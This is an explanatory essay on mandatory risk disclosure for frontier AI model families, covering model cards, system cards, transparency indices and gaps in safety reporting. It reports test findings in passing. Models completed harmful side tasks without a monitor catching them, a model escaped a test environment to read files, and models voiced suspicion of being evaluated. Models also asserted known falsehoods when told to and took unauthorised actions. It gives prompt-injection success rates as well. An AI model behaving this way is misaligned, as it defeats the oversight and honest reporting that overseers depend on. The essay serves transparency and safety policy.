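# Standard risk disclosure for every deployed frontier AI model

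## What risk disclosure is and what covering every model would mean

Risk disclosure means telling people outside a company what harm its product could do, how the company tested for that harm and what it did to reduce it. A drug label does this for a medicine. An AI developer, the company that trains and releases a model, usually does it in a document published with the model, either a short model card or a much longer system card. Developers mostly choose the form of these documents, although California, New York and Illinois now require a public report on some models. The policy question is whether regulators should require the same disclosure for every model a developer sells, including the small, cheap and specialised ones.

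Most of the rules concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes them as the most capable subset of foundation models, which are expensive to train and can be used in many applications. The companies that signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in 2024 used a similar definition, which covers models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models" (quoted in Partnership on AI's *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency*).

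Companies can't be sure how definitions like these apply to their models, so legislators usually set a threshold for the computing power used in training, measured in floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold for "systemic risk" at 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since rescinded, set its threshold at 10²⁶. Training computation is an imperfect guide to danger, though. Bommasani and colleagues point out that developers need less and less of it to reach a given level of performance, citing the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, so a fixed threshold will miss increasingly capable models over time.

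### One family and its members

Developers usually sell a model family, made up of a flagship, smaller or faster versions, specialised versions and dated updates. Anthropic's Claude models show how much the members of one family can differ. The company's *Models overview* compares four current models, and a fifth, Mythos 5.2, is available only to approved customers. Prices are per million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

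| Model | Main purpose | Price, input / output | Biology safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | Security and life-science work | $8 / $40 | Lighter than Fable's |
| Fable 5.2 | The hardest reasoning and long autonomous tasks | $8 / $40 | Block most biology research |
| Opus 5.5 | Long coding and office work | $4 / $20 | Broad filters, which also restrict research with both good and harmful uses |
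| Sonnet 5.5 | Everyday work at higher speed | $2 / $10 | Narrower filters, aimed at known weapons |
| Haiku 5.5 | High-volume work such as sorting and summarising | from $0.10 / $0.50 | The same narrower filters |

The obvious difference between Haiku and Fable is size. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026) presents Haiku as a small model, and its lowest price is an eightieth of Fable's. But Anthropic's public summaries of these models don't give their sizes, and price is only a rough guide to size, since Fable 5.2 outscores Fable 5.1 and costs a fifth less.

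The summaries also give little detail about training. Those on Anthropic's Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026) describe the process in almost the same way for every model. Each was pretrained on large datasets to acquire its command of language, then underwent "substantial post-training" to shape its behaviour. An outsider cannot tell from this whether Haiku 5.5 is a compressed copy of a bigger Claude model or was trained separately. The answer would affect whether test results for one model apply to another.

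Developers also add skills. Some come from tools, such as web search and code execution, and Anthropic's programming interface reports which models can use them. Others come from training in a particular field, but a model can also pick up a dangerous skill without anyone intending it. In its system card for Sonnet 5, the predecessor of Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic said that any hacking ability probably came from the model's general capabilities rather than targeted training. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reported that Haiku 5.5, the cheapest Claude model, had also become better at finding software vulnerabilities.

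Safeguards, the measures that limit harm from a model, can turn one model into two products. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), but Fable has stronger filters for cybersecurity and biology. When those filters block a request, Opus 4.8 answers it if the subject is cybersecurity and Opus 5 answers it if the subject is biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A customer who picks Fable will therefore sometimes get answers from an older model with a different safety record. The switch is automatic in most of Anthropic's own applications. Companies that use Fable through the programming interface have to set it up themselves, as Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains.

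That last difference is about access. Deployment means making a model available to people outside the company that trained it, so Mythos 5.2 counts as deployed even though most people cannot use it. Users reach the other Claude models through Anthropic's app, claude.ai, or through products built on Claude by other companies, called downstream providers. A downstream provider's software sends requests to the model over an application programming interface (API). On claude.ai, the model also receives standing instructions from Anthropic, called a system prompt. Anthropic's API tests omit these instructions, and the results can differ considerably. In a test on political topics, Sonnet 5.5 scored 60.2% for acknowledging other points of view on claude.ai and 41.4% over the API.

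Some risks fall with model size, and if all of them did, a report on the flagship would cover every smaller model. Anthropic tested whether its models could complete a harmful side task without an automated monitor catching them. On one test, when the monitor could not read the model's reasoning, Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6% of the time and Opus 5.5 49%.

The order is reversed for prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the model reads. Given 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Haiku 5.5 in 7.1% of cases and against Opus 5.5 in 1.0%, with Anthropic's extra product protections switched off. Haiku is also the model that Anthropic recommends for browser use and live customer support, where hostile text is fairly likely to appear. Old models also remain available. Anthropic's price list has 21 models, and its interface still offers Haiku 4.5, against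 which the same attackers succeeded 83.2% of the time.

### Warnings, documentation and their readers

A warning is a short message meant to change what a user does. People often confuse it with documentation, which is a record that lets someone check a claim or compare two products. A warning fails if nobody notices it, however accurate it is, but documentation can work with only a dozen readers if one of them can catch a mistake.

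Anthropic's Transparency Hub is documentation that gives test results and refers readers to the system cards for the rest. It also contains a warning that Claude "is not a substitute for professional advice or medical care". The warning probably doesn't change much behaviour there, because the person asking about a symptom is in the chat window, on a different page.

Disclosure has three audiences with different needs. Users need to know what to do differently, and will probably spend only a few seconds reading. Downstream providers need more detail because they choose which model to build on and which protections to add. For instance, Opus 5.5 was more likely than Opus 5 to pass judgement on a photo of the user's body when the request was ambiguous. The system prompt on claude.ai reduces this, but a company that builds a fitness app over the API doesn't get that protection unless it writes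 its own instructions, which it can only do if it knows about the problem. Regulators and outside researchers need enough detail about the test method to judge whether a result is meaningful.

Some information suits only one of these audiences. Bommasani and colleagues lean towards publication, arguing that citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to spot harm from a technology. They accept that sensitive material may have to go to a government agency or a credible auditor instead.

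### Why make disclosure compulsory

The basic argument for disclosure is that developers know more about their models than buyers, the public or the state do, and have commercial reasons to share that knowledge selectively. The California report makes this argument at length but does not endorse any particular bill. Governor Gavin Newsom asked for the report in September 2024, the same month he vetoed SB 1047, a frontier AI safety bill. A group of scholars led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes delivered it in June 2025.

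Its main example is tobacco. Cigarette makers' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, while they campaigned publicly to cast doubt on that finding. When federal regulation arrived in 1966, it required only one line on the packet, that smoking "may be hazardous to your health", which the companies had lobbied for over anything stronger. The public didn't see the companies' evidence until much later, through lawsuits that ended in a settlement in 1998. Bommasani and colleagues put the settlement payments over the first 25 years at $200 billion to $240 billion. They describe similar conduct in the oil industry, where ExxonMobil researchers modelled global warming with 63–83% accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative.

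We can't predict how AI companies will behave from the misconduct of two other industries, and the California group does not attribute the same motives to AI companies, many of which have published safety frameworks. But the two cases show that a company can withhold evidence of serious harm for decades if nobody can force it to disclose it. For AI, the report relies on the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on what they made public. The average score was 47% for risks, 31% for measures against those risks and 15% for the effects of models once in use. The scores are two years old, and low scores show only that developers did not publish information, which is weaker evidence than proof that anyone hid bad news.

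Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue from the buyer's side. Businesses hesitate to adopt AI, they say, because they cannot measure its risks. They write the value of an AI investment to a cautious buyer as

E(X) − λσ(X)

where E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is the spread of possible outcomes and λ is how much the buyer dislikes risk. Suppose a product has an expected return of 100 and a spread of 20, and λ is 1. It is worth 80. A buyer who cannot tell it from a rival with a spread of 70 may assume the worst and value it at 30, in which case the careful developer earns nothing for its care. Standardised disclosure would help buyers, insurers and auditors tell the two products apart.

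The market argument is weakest for the most severe harms. As Tomei and colleagues acknowledge, the expected return in the formula is the buyer's own and leaves out harm to everyone else unless somebody adds it. A firm that buys a customer-service model does not bear the losses if a stranger uses the same model to help make a weapon. The case for requiring disclosure therefore has to rest mainly on the public's need to know.

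Critics of mandatory disclosure say that it can reveal vulnerabilities and trade secrets, that reporting slows development, and that in the United States a duty to publish may count as compelled speech under the First Amendment. Bommasani and colleagues answer that companies already produce much of this information for their own use, that they can give commercially sensitive parts to the government alone, and that courts are more likely to uphold a duty to state "purely factual and uncontroversial" information. They also think the industry is so opaque that it could disclose considerably more before facing any of these trade-offs.

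Developers also cannot disclose risks they do not know about. The California report says developers alone cannot fully understand their models' risks, so it calls for outside testing. The problem persists. Help Net Security reports that, in tests, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that they were being evaluated than any other recent Claude model did, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A compulsory form could usefully tell readers about that uncertainty, but it could not remove it.

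### Three meanings of "uniform"

An argument for compulsory disclosure is not yet an argument for the same disclosure everywhere. Bommasani and colleagues themselves expect laws to use thresholds, which they regard as imperfect but necessary. And "the same disclosure" is ambiguous. It can mean any of these:

- **Uniform coverage:** every model that a developer deploys has a disclosure, though the documents may differ in length and layout.
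- **Uniform form:** every document follows one template, with the same headings and the same way of reporting tests, though the contents differ.
- **Uniform wording:** every model carries the same warning text.

A regulator can adopt any one of them without the other two. Anthropic's Transparency Hub comes close to coverage without form, at least for recent models. Each has its own summary, but the one for Sonnet 5.5 covers political even-handedness and honesty, the one for Haiku 5.5 covers election questions and prompt injection, and the one for Opus 5.5 covers eating disorders and attempts to escape a closed test environment. Someone choosing between Haiku and Sonnet could not compare their honesty from the summaries. A law that prescribed a detailed template but applied it only above a computing threshold would produce form without coverage. Cigarette packets after 1966 had uniform wording,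 with the same line on every brand but none of the evidence behind it.

Uniform coverage makes sense if smaller models pose risks that the flagship's report would miss, and the prompt injection results suggest they do. Uniform form helps people compare models, but it requires prior agreement on what to measure. That agreement was missing in 2024, when Partnership on AI compared eight national and international frameworks. Documentation was a common feature, but most of the frameworks gave little detail about what the documents should contain or look like.

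Uniform wording is the most demanding option, because the same sentence has to be true and useful for every product that carries it. A statement that the model makes mistakes would be true of every product but of little use to users. A statement about how the model handles dangerous biology questions would have to fit both Fable 5.2, which passes many of them to an older model, and Mythos 5.2, which is meant to answer them for approved researchers.

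## Model cards and system cards

### The original template

The idea of a single template for every AI model predates today's chatbots. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page record with each model they release. The paper, written mostly by Google researchers, was a response to errors discovered only after companies had put models into use. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and her later work with other researchers showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Models at the time came with little or no documentation that would have warned a buyer.

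"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes a nine-section template and an example completed for a small model that decides whether a face in a photograph is smiling. The model was trained and tested on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs.

| Section | Purpose | Entry for the smile detector |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Who built it, when, which version and type | Google and University of Toronto, 2018, version 1 |
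| Intended use | Planned uses and users, and uses to avoid | Finding smiling photos, describing images to blind people; unsuitable for judging emotion |
| Factors | Groups, equipment and conditions that may affect results | Age and gender tested; race, skin type, camera and lighting untested |
| Metrics | What the developer measured, and why | Four error rates, with 95% confidence intervals |
| Evaluation data | What the developer tested the model on | CelebA test images |
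| Training data | What the model learned from, as far as the developer can disclose it | CelebA training images |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and combination of groups | Error rates by age and gender |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms and measures against them | The faces belong to public figures |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining gaps | No data on race or skin type; only two gender categories |

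The quantitative analyses are the heart of the card. The four error rates for the smile detector answer slightly different questions:

- **False positive rate:** of the faces that are not smiling, how many does the model label as smiling?
- **False negative rate:** of the faces that are smiling, how many does it miss?
- **False discovery rate:** of the faces it labels as smiling, how many are not?
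- **False omission rate:** of the faces it labels as not smiling, how many are?

Overall, all four rates fell between 4% and 14%, but the false discovery rate was much higher for older men than for any other group, and men as a whole had a higher false negative rate.

The card shows the results for each group as bars on a chart. An example with invented numbers illustrates why this breakdown matters. Suppose the model labels 1,000 faces as smiling, and 100 of them belong to older men. It is wrong about 30 of those men and 45 of the other 900 people. The false discovery rate is then 7.5% overall, 30% for older men and 5% for everyone else. A buyer who saw only the overall rate would have no reason to worry about using the model in an app for pensioners.

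Mitchell and colleagues wanted results for combinations of groups because a developer who looks at age and gender separately can miss a problem. They give the example of a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors by Emma DeGraffenreid and other Black women. The judges reasoned that the company could not be discriminating against Black women, since it hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for its factories. But the secretaries were all White and the Black factory workers were all men.

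The paper's second card covers a filter for toxic online comments. Version 1 performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 did much better, so a card for one version would have misled users of the other. The paper concludes that each new release needs an updated card. The card also omits some details of the filter's training data, which it describes as proprietary. The template allows this.

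"Model Cards for Model Reporting", which proposed the cards, acknowledges that a card's accuracy depends on the honesty of the people who write it. Mitchell and colleagues thought it unlikely, at least in the near term, that cards could be standardised enough to prevent misleading ones, and they wanted outside audits and adversarial testing as well.

### From two pages to two hundred

A smile detector does one task whose results anyone can check, but a general-purpose model can write software, discuss symptoms and operate a web browser. Its developer therefore cannot list all its uses or choose four error rates that cover them. People can also misuse it in ways they could not misuse a smile detector. Developers responded by adding dangerous-capability tests, which check whether a model could help someone cause severe harm, and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack the model. They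 also began to report how well their safeguards work and how the model behaves under pressure or when its inputs suggest that nobody is monitoring it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, shows how far this has gone. It has at least 210 pages. The contents list alone takes up five, and the main chapters are these:

| Chapter | Approximate pages | Main subjects |
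|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 3 | Training, usage policy, outside testers |
| Responsible Scaling Policy evaluations | 31 | Catastrophic risks: chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, misalignment |
| Cyber | 14 | Ability to find and exploit software flaws, and filters against misuse |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | 18 | Harmful requests, child safety, mental health, bias |
| Agentic safety | 13 | Misuse of the model as an agent, prompt injection |
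| Alignment assessment | 49 | Deception, cooperation with misuse, evasion of oversight |
| Model welfare | 27 | The model's apparent preferences and distress |
| Capabilities | 40 | Coding, science, office work, languages |

The summary takes four pages, at least twice the length that Mitchell and colleagues proposed for a whole card. A two-page card could have listed Anthropic's conclusions only without the evidence for them. The summary is fairly candid about the model's risks. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The company raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It also reported that the model was more willing than recent Claude models to assert things it knew to be false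 when instructed to, and that it had broken out of a test environment to read files during outside testing. A test of the model's ability to run influence campaigns was inconclusive, partly because the model had reached the top of the scale.

The extra length makes these cards harder to read in full. When Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who regularly reviews them, covered the previous version's 319-page card in June, he told readers in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that he would skip over what had not changed much. If a specialist does that, a company choosing a model for its help desk will probably read the summary at most. Long documents also contain more mistakes. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected charts in three sections that had named Mythos instead of Fable. The two products have different safeguards, so the label matters. Anthropic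 listed the corrections publicly.

A longer document does not necessarily make a developer's judgement easier to check. When Anthropic decided in November that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its higher threshold for biological risk, Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but complained that readers could not tell what test score would have changed it. A separate standard, STREAM, covers how developers should report such tests.

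Some of the original card's contents have nearly vanished. The September card describes the model's training in less than a page, which doesn't give the model's size. Judging by its contents list, the closest it comes to the breakdown by age and gender is about three pages on a test of social bias and a short section on performance in different languages. *The Claude 4 System Card is a Wild Read*, a newsletter article about an earlier Claude card, blamed competition for the shift from architecture and training data to safety testing. Competition plausibly explains the omissions, since rivals could use the details, but it doesn't explain why the safety chapters grew so much. The greater range of things a model can do seems a better explanation for that growth.

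The cards also no longer have fixed headings. Drug labels have the same sections in the same order, but AI developers choose their own chapters and tests. The September card compares Claude with other companies' models, but most of the figures for those models come from the companies' own publications or from public leaderboards.

### How much of a voluntary card gets filled in

The short model card is still used on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models for download. Hugging Face recommends a standard set of sections but doesn't require them. In *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang, Rajani and colleagues examined all 74,970 models on the site in October 2022 and found cards for 32,111 of them, or 43%. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

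Having a card did not mean having a complete one. The researchers used keywords to detect which sections each card contained:

| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers described how they had built the model but mostly left out how well it worked and where it failed. Even among the 100 most downloaded models, fewer than half had a card with an evaluation section. Developers who did report results tended to give one average for the whole test set, the practice Mitchell and colleagues had set out to end. The share of cards with a training section was also rising, while the shares with limitations and evaluation sections were falling.

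The environmental section was the rarest, but its share was also rising because some software that builds models writes part of the card automatically. About 85% of environmental sections came from such software. Developers seem willing to disclose something when it takes no effort. Automation works for a measurement such as carbon emissions, which a program can record during training, but it works less well for a model's limitations, which somebody has to think about.

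Liang and colleagues also tested whether a card makes any difference to a model's use. They chose 42 popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the authors, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for them, which averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each. The team compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, and did the same for 92 similar models that got no new card. The effect of the cards is the difference between the two changes:

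effect = (change in models with new cards) − (change in models without)

Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison group showed no significant change. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% in the comparison group, so the cards had no visible effect.

The paper suggests that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This isn't very convincing, because the second batch went up only a week later and its three weeks also included Thanksgiving. With so few models, the difference between the batches could easily be chance. Downloads are also a poor measure of safety, since a good card should sometimes persuade a reader not to use the model. The 40 minutes may be the more useful finding. A short card for a small model takes very little work if the test results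 already exist, though running the tests may take a lot more.

These data are four years old. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) checked 100 Hugging Face model cards and found that over 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, but only about 20% covered interpretability, meaning how to understand why the model produces its outputs. The sample is too small, and was chosen too differently, to show whether cards have improved since 2022.

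### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Hugging Face hosts many hobby projects, so its cards may be a poor guide to what large companies disclose. The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers those companies, and the California group used its 2024 edition. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each. Of these, 34 cover a model's inputs, such as data and computing power; 30 cover the model itself, including its risks; and 36 cover what happens after release. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then dispute the results or supply more information, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

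The final average was 41 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. All three sell mainly to businesses. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36. Mistral scored 18, and Midjourney and xAI scored 14 each. IBM's score shows that a commercial developer can disclose nearly everything on the list, but the companies with the most capable models may have more to lose by doing so. Google told the researchers that exact figures for training computation, combined with other details, could help rivals or attackers reverse-engineer its methods.

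Companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, averaging 15%. They averaged 25% on how people use their models and 26% on computing power. Six of the 13 companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. Wan and colleagues conclude that common documents such as model cards and technical reports generally leave out essential facts about the model.

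Twelve companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at launch. Three showed whether their measures against those risks worked. Only IBM published a risk test in enough detail for outsiders to repeat it. The researchers attribute this gap to commercial incentives, since good capability results help sell a model while published risks could help somebody sue. If they are right, voluntary documents will continue to report more about capabilities than risks, whatever template developers use.

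The scores of 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025 don't measure the same thing. For 2025, the researchers wrote 55 new indicators, adapted 36 and kept only 9 unchanged, and they made several of the adapted ones stricter. They also added companies, including xAI and DeepSeek. Only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary. The researchers had to compile reports for six developers themselves, and those developers scored about half as much on average as the ones that wrote their own. The earlier rise from 37 to 58 is also hard to interpret, because 2024 was the first year in which the researchers asked companies to submit reports, and much of the improvement came from information disclosed in them.

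Some of the decline is real, though. Of the nine companies scored in both years, seven scored lower, and a few stopped answering questions that had not changed. AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data in 2024 but later stopped. OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power. Mistral's drop of 37 points is harder to interpret, since its flagship had changed from a model anyone could download to one it kept private.

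The 2025 edition also offers some evidence that a good template helps. For the first time, the researchers gave companies a sample answer for each indicator, and the replies became more specific and more alike. IBM, which followed the samples closely, listed a separate score for each type of harm instead of referring readers to a technical report.

The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest. AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026) describes the closest thing to a 2026 update, a Partnership on AI review that drew on more than 150 documents to examine what 13 developers publish about their models' effects after release. The review doesn't produce a comparable score.

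The Index has a large gap for a rule that would cover every model, because it scores each company on a single flagship, such as Claude 4 for Anthropic and o3 for OpenAI. A developer could publish nothing about its smaller models without losing a point.

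## Which models in a family get a safety report

Developers decide for themselves which models get a safety report. In the spring of 2025, Google left its best model without one for three weeks, and OpenAI decided that a new model did not need one.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and a promise without a deadline

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, on March 25, 2025, and published a six-page model card on April 16. Before then, Google said the model was still "experimental" and would get a card once it was public and stable, according to Android Police's *Google Gemini's frenzied AI releases seem to sideline AI safety reports*. But people were already using the model, including on Google's free tier. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had launched at the start of the year, also had no card, even though Google no longer called it experimental.

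On April 2 a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Google had run its evaluations before the release and that a report was "forthcoming", so a lack of testing doesn't seem to have caused the delay. A week later Google still hadn't published the model card. It may have needed time to write up the results, though the card was only six pages long.

At the White House in July 2023, Google and six other companies promised to publish a report on every significant new model more powerful than the industry's existing best, including the results of safety evaluations. According to Fortune, Google committed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to disclosing its models' capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses, and to being open about its risk assessments. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google in an open letter of breaking the Seoul promise. Google replied that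 it was keeping its public commitments, including those made in Seoul.

Google's reply is defensible on the wording because neither promise set a deadline, but that mostly shows how weak the promises were. A company that chose Gemini 2.5 Pro for a product in the model's first week had to decide without the card, and getting it two weeks later was little help.

The card was also thin. Fortune reported that an AI governance expert called it meagre. Meta's card for Llama 4, which was about as long, drew similar criticism. When Google updated the model in May, it also changed the names used in the card. It explained in a footnote that the model it had been calling "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" was now "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)", and that "Preview" now meant the May version. A reader who missed the footnote could easily attribute one version's results to the other.

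xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, probably left a longer gap that summer. It released Grok 4 on July 9, and safety researchers at rival companies soon complained that it had published no safety report. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) gives August 20 as the date of its last update, so an earlier version may have existed, but six weeks seems the likelier delay.

### GPT-4.1 and the word "frontier"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on April 14, 2025, two days before Google's card appeared. The company said it would not publish a safety report because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". According to Fortune, its reasoning was that it already had stronger models, reasoning models such as o3 that work through a problem step by step before answering.

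Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an American policy group, countered that GPT-4.1's improvements made a report more important, since risk tends to rise with capability. OpenAI partly conceded in May by publishing a web page of safety results that included GPT-4.1's. The page covered disallowed content, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), false statements and which instructions a model follows when they conflict, but not dangerous-capability tests.

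OpenAI was probably right that o3 posed the greater risk. But if "frontier" means a company's best model, a model can stop qualifying for a report because the company releases a better one, without becoming any safer. The same reasoning would have excused OpenAI from reporting on GPT-6 Sol, released in September 2026, because it is clearly weaker than GPT-6 Astra. Yet OpenAI treats GPT-6 Sol as having "High" capability in both cybersecurity and biology, a level that requires special safeguards under the Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks.

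### One card for six models

OpenAI had already taken a broader approach with GPT-5 in August 2025. ChatGPT automatically sent each question to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model, and switched to a mini version once the user reached a usage limit. A report on any one of these models would have described only some of the answers that a person received. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) therefore covers six:

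| Model | Role | Coverage in the card |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | Harder problems | Main text, in the most detail |
| gpt-5-main | Most questions | Main text |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | Smaller reasoning model | A few tests in the main text, the rest in an appendix |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | Smallest and fastest, for software developers | A few tests in the main text, the rest in an appendix |
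| gpt-5-main-mini | Backup for gpt-5-main | Appendix |
| gpt-5-thinking-pro | gpt-5-thinking with extra computing power for each answer | Safety tests not repeated |

The appendix has four tests: two sets of requests for disallowed content, one set of jailbreaks and one set of harmful requests that include images. OpenAI paid less attention to the small models' subtler failings. It published results on sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with the user, only for the two main models. Its four deception tests compared gpt-5-thinking with the older o3 and left out the mini and nano versions. ChatGPT users who had used up their allowance were therefore talking, not by choice, to a model that the card covered in much less detail.

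OpenAI did not rerun its safety tests on gpt-5-thinking-pro because it considered the results for gpt-5-thinking "strong proxies". The two are the same model, but Pro does more computing in parallel before it answers. The argument is reasonable for refusals but less convincing for dangerous capabilities, because extra computing can make a model better at a harmful task. In a later OpenAI test of finding flaws in browser software, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol did about equally well when they wrote similar amounts, but GPT-5.6 Sol's best score was 79.1% and GPT-6 Sol's was 66.3%, because GPT-5.6 Sol could keep working for longer. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking left out the Pro version altogether.

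### Addenda

Developers update models much more often than they write full cards. For these updates, OpenAI has often published an addendum, a short supplement that reports new results and refers readers to the original card for everything else.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), published three months after the GPT-5 card, is typical. OpenAI reran its tests for disallowed content, jailbreaks and images, and reported results for mental health and emotional reliance, which it had recently added to its standard checks. It did not describe the safeguards again, since they were "largely the same". It carried over GPT-5's classification as a high biological risk. For cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, it said near-final versions had no plausible chance of reaching the High level, but gave no scores.

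The new tests were worth running because they found regressions. GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on harassment, hateful language and sexual content, and worse on self-harm prompts that included images. GPT-5.1 Instant did better than the August version of GPT-5's fast model on all the disallowed-content tests, but slightly worse than the October version on four of them, including mental health and emotional reliance. So OpenAI had already changed the fast model once while keeping the name GPT-5, and by its own tests that change mattered more for some users than the move to 5.1.

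Addenda save work for the developer but make safety information harder for readers to piece together. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published a month after GPT-5.1, introduced GPT-5.2 and described its safety approach as largely the same as in the GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 cards. A reader who wanted to know GPT-5.2's safeguards therefore had to consult all three documents and work out what had changed.

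### The model families of late 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now organise their reports differently. The table includes GPT-6 as well as GPT-6.2 because the GPT-6 report shows OpenAI's use of appendices most clearly.

| Developer | Models | Safety document |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | One shared system card |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Its own system card, September 3 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Appendix to the Astra card, added September 22 |
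| OpenAI | Dots, always-on agents that use GPT-6 Astra | Second appendix, added September 29 |
| Anthropic | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | One shared system card |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | A separate summary for each on the Transparency Hub |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Its own model card, February |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon | Unconfirmed |

Google usually writes a full safety report on a frontier model and summarises it in a model card, according to Google DeepMind's frontier safety page. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) follows this pattern of one card per model. Gemini 4 will show whether Google can keep doing this at its pace of releases, since it announced Carbon only two weeks after launching Argon.

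OpenAI's coverage has improved since GPT-4.1. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covered a flagship and two cheaper models from the start. GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model in its family, launched with results from dangerous-capability tests.

It is harder to decide whether specialised versions of a model need their own safety report. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* mentions Astra for Law, a "configuration" of GPT-6.2 Astra for lawyers that scores higher than ordinary Astra on a test of legal work. A configuration could be anything from a few standing instructions to further training. If it is only instructions, most of Astra's safety results probably still apply, but further training would make that much less certain.

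### Why a flagship's results may not carry over

A developer may make a small model by distillation, which means training it to imitate a larger model's answers. The small model could learn the larger model's ordinary refusals and still fail against attacks that were rare in its training examples.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on narrower material, can also change a model's behaviour. One expert complained to Fortune that Google did not publish results for the fine-tuned versions of its models, such as those for coding or cybersecurity, even though they can behave very differently from the original.

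Safeguards vary too. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna with the safeguards it had built for GPT-5.6, but Astra had stronger protections because OpenAI had rated its hacking ability "Critical", the level above High. A test of Astra with all its protections switched on would therefore be weak evidence of how well protected Luna is.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is the best evidence on how much siblings differ, because OpenAI ran many of the same tests on all three models:

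| Test | Astra | Sol | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to the most severe biology requests | 99.8% | 99.8% | 98.5% |
| Severe biology jailbreaks resisted | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Cybersecurity jailbreaks resisted | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |
| Working attacks built on recently disclosed software flaws | 31.5% | 5.5% | 0% |
| Unauthorised action after finding a message board for AI agents | 0% | 11% | 0% |
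| Control over its own written reasoning | 60.9% | 23.2% | Not tested |

The three models perform almost the same on the first biology test. On the second, which used attacks designed to break older OpenAI models, the attacks succeeded about 27% of the time against Luna and about 2% against Astra. A reader who saw only the first row might well conclude that Astra's report could stand in for Luna's. These figures exclude OpenAI's production safeguards, such as filters that check the model's answers, so real attackers would succeed less often.

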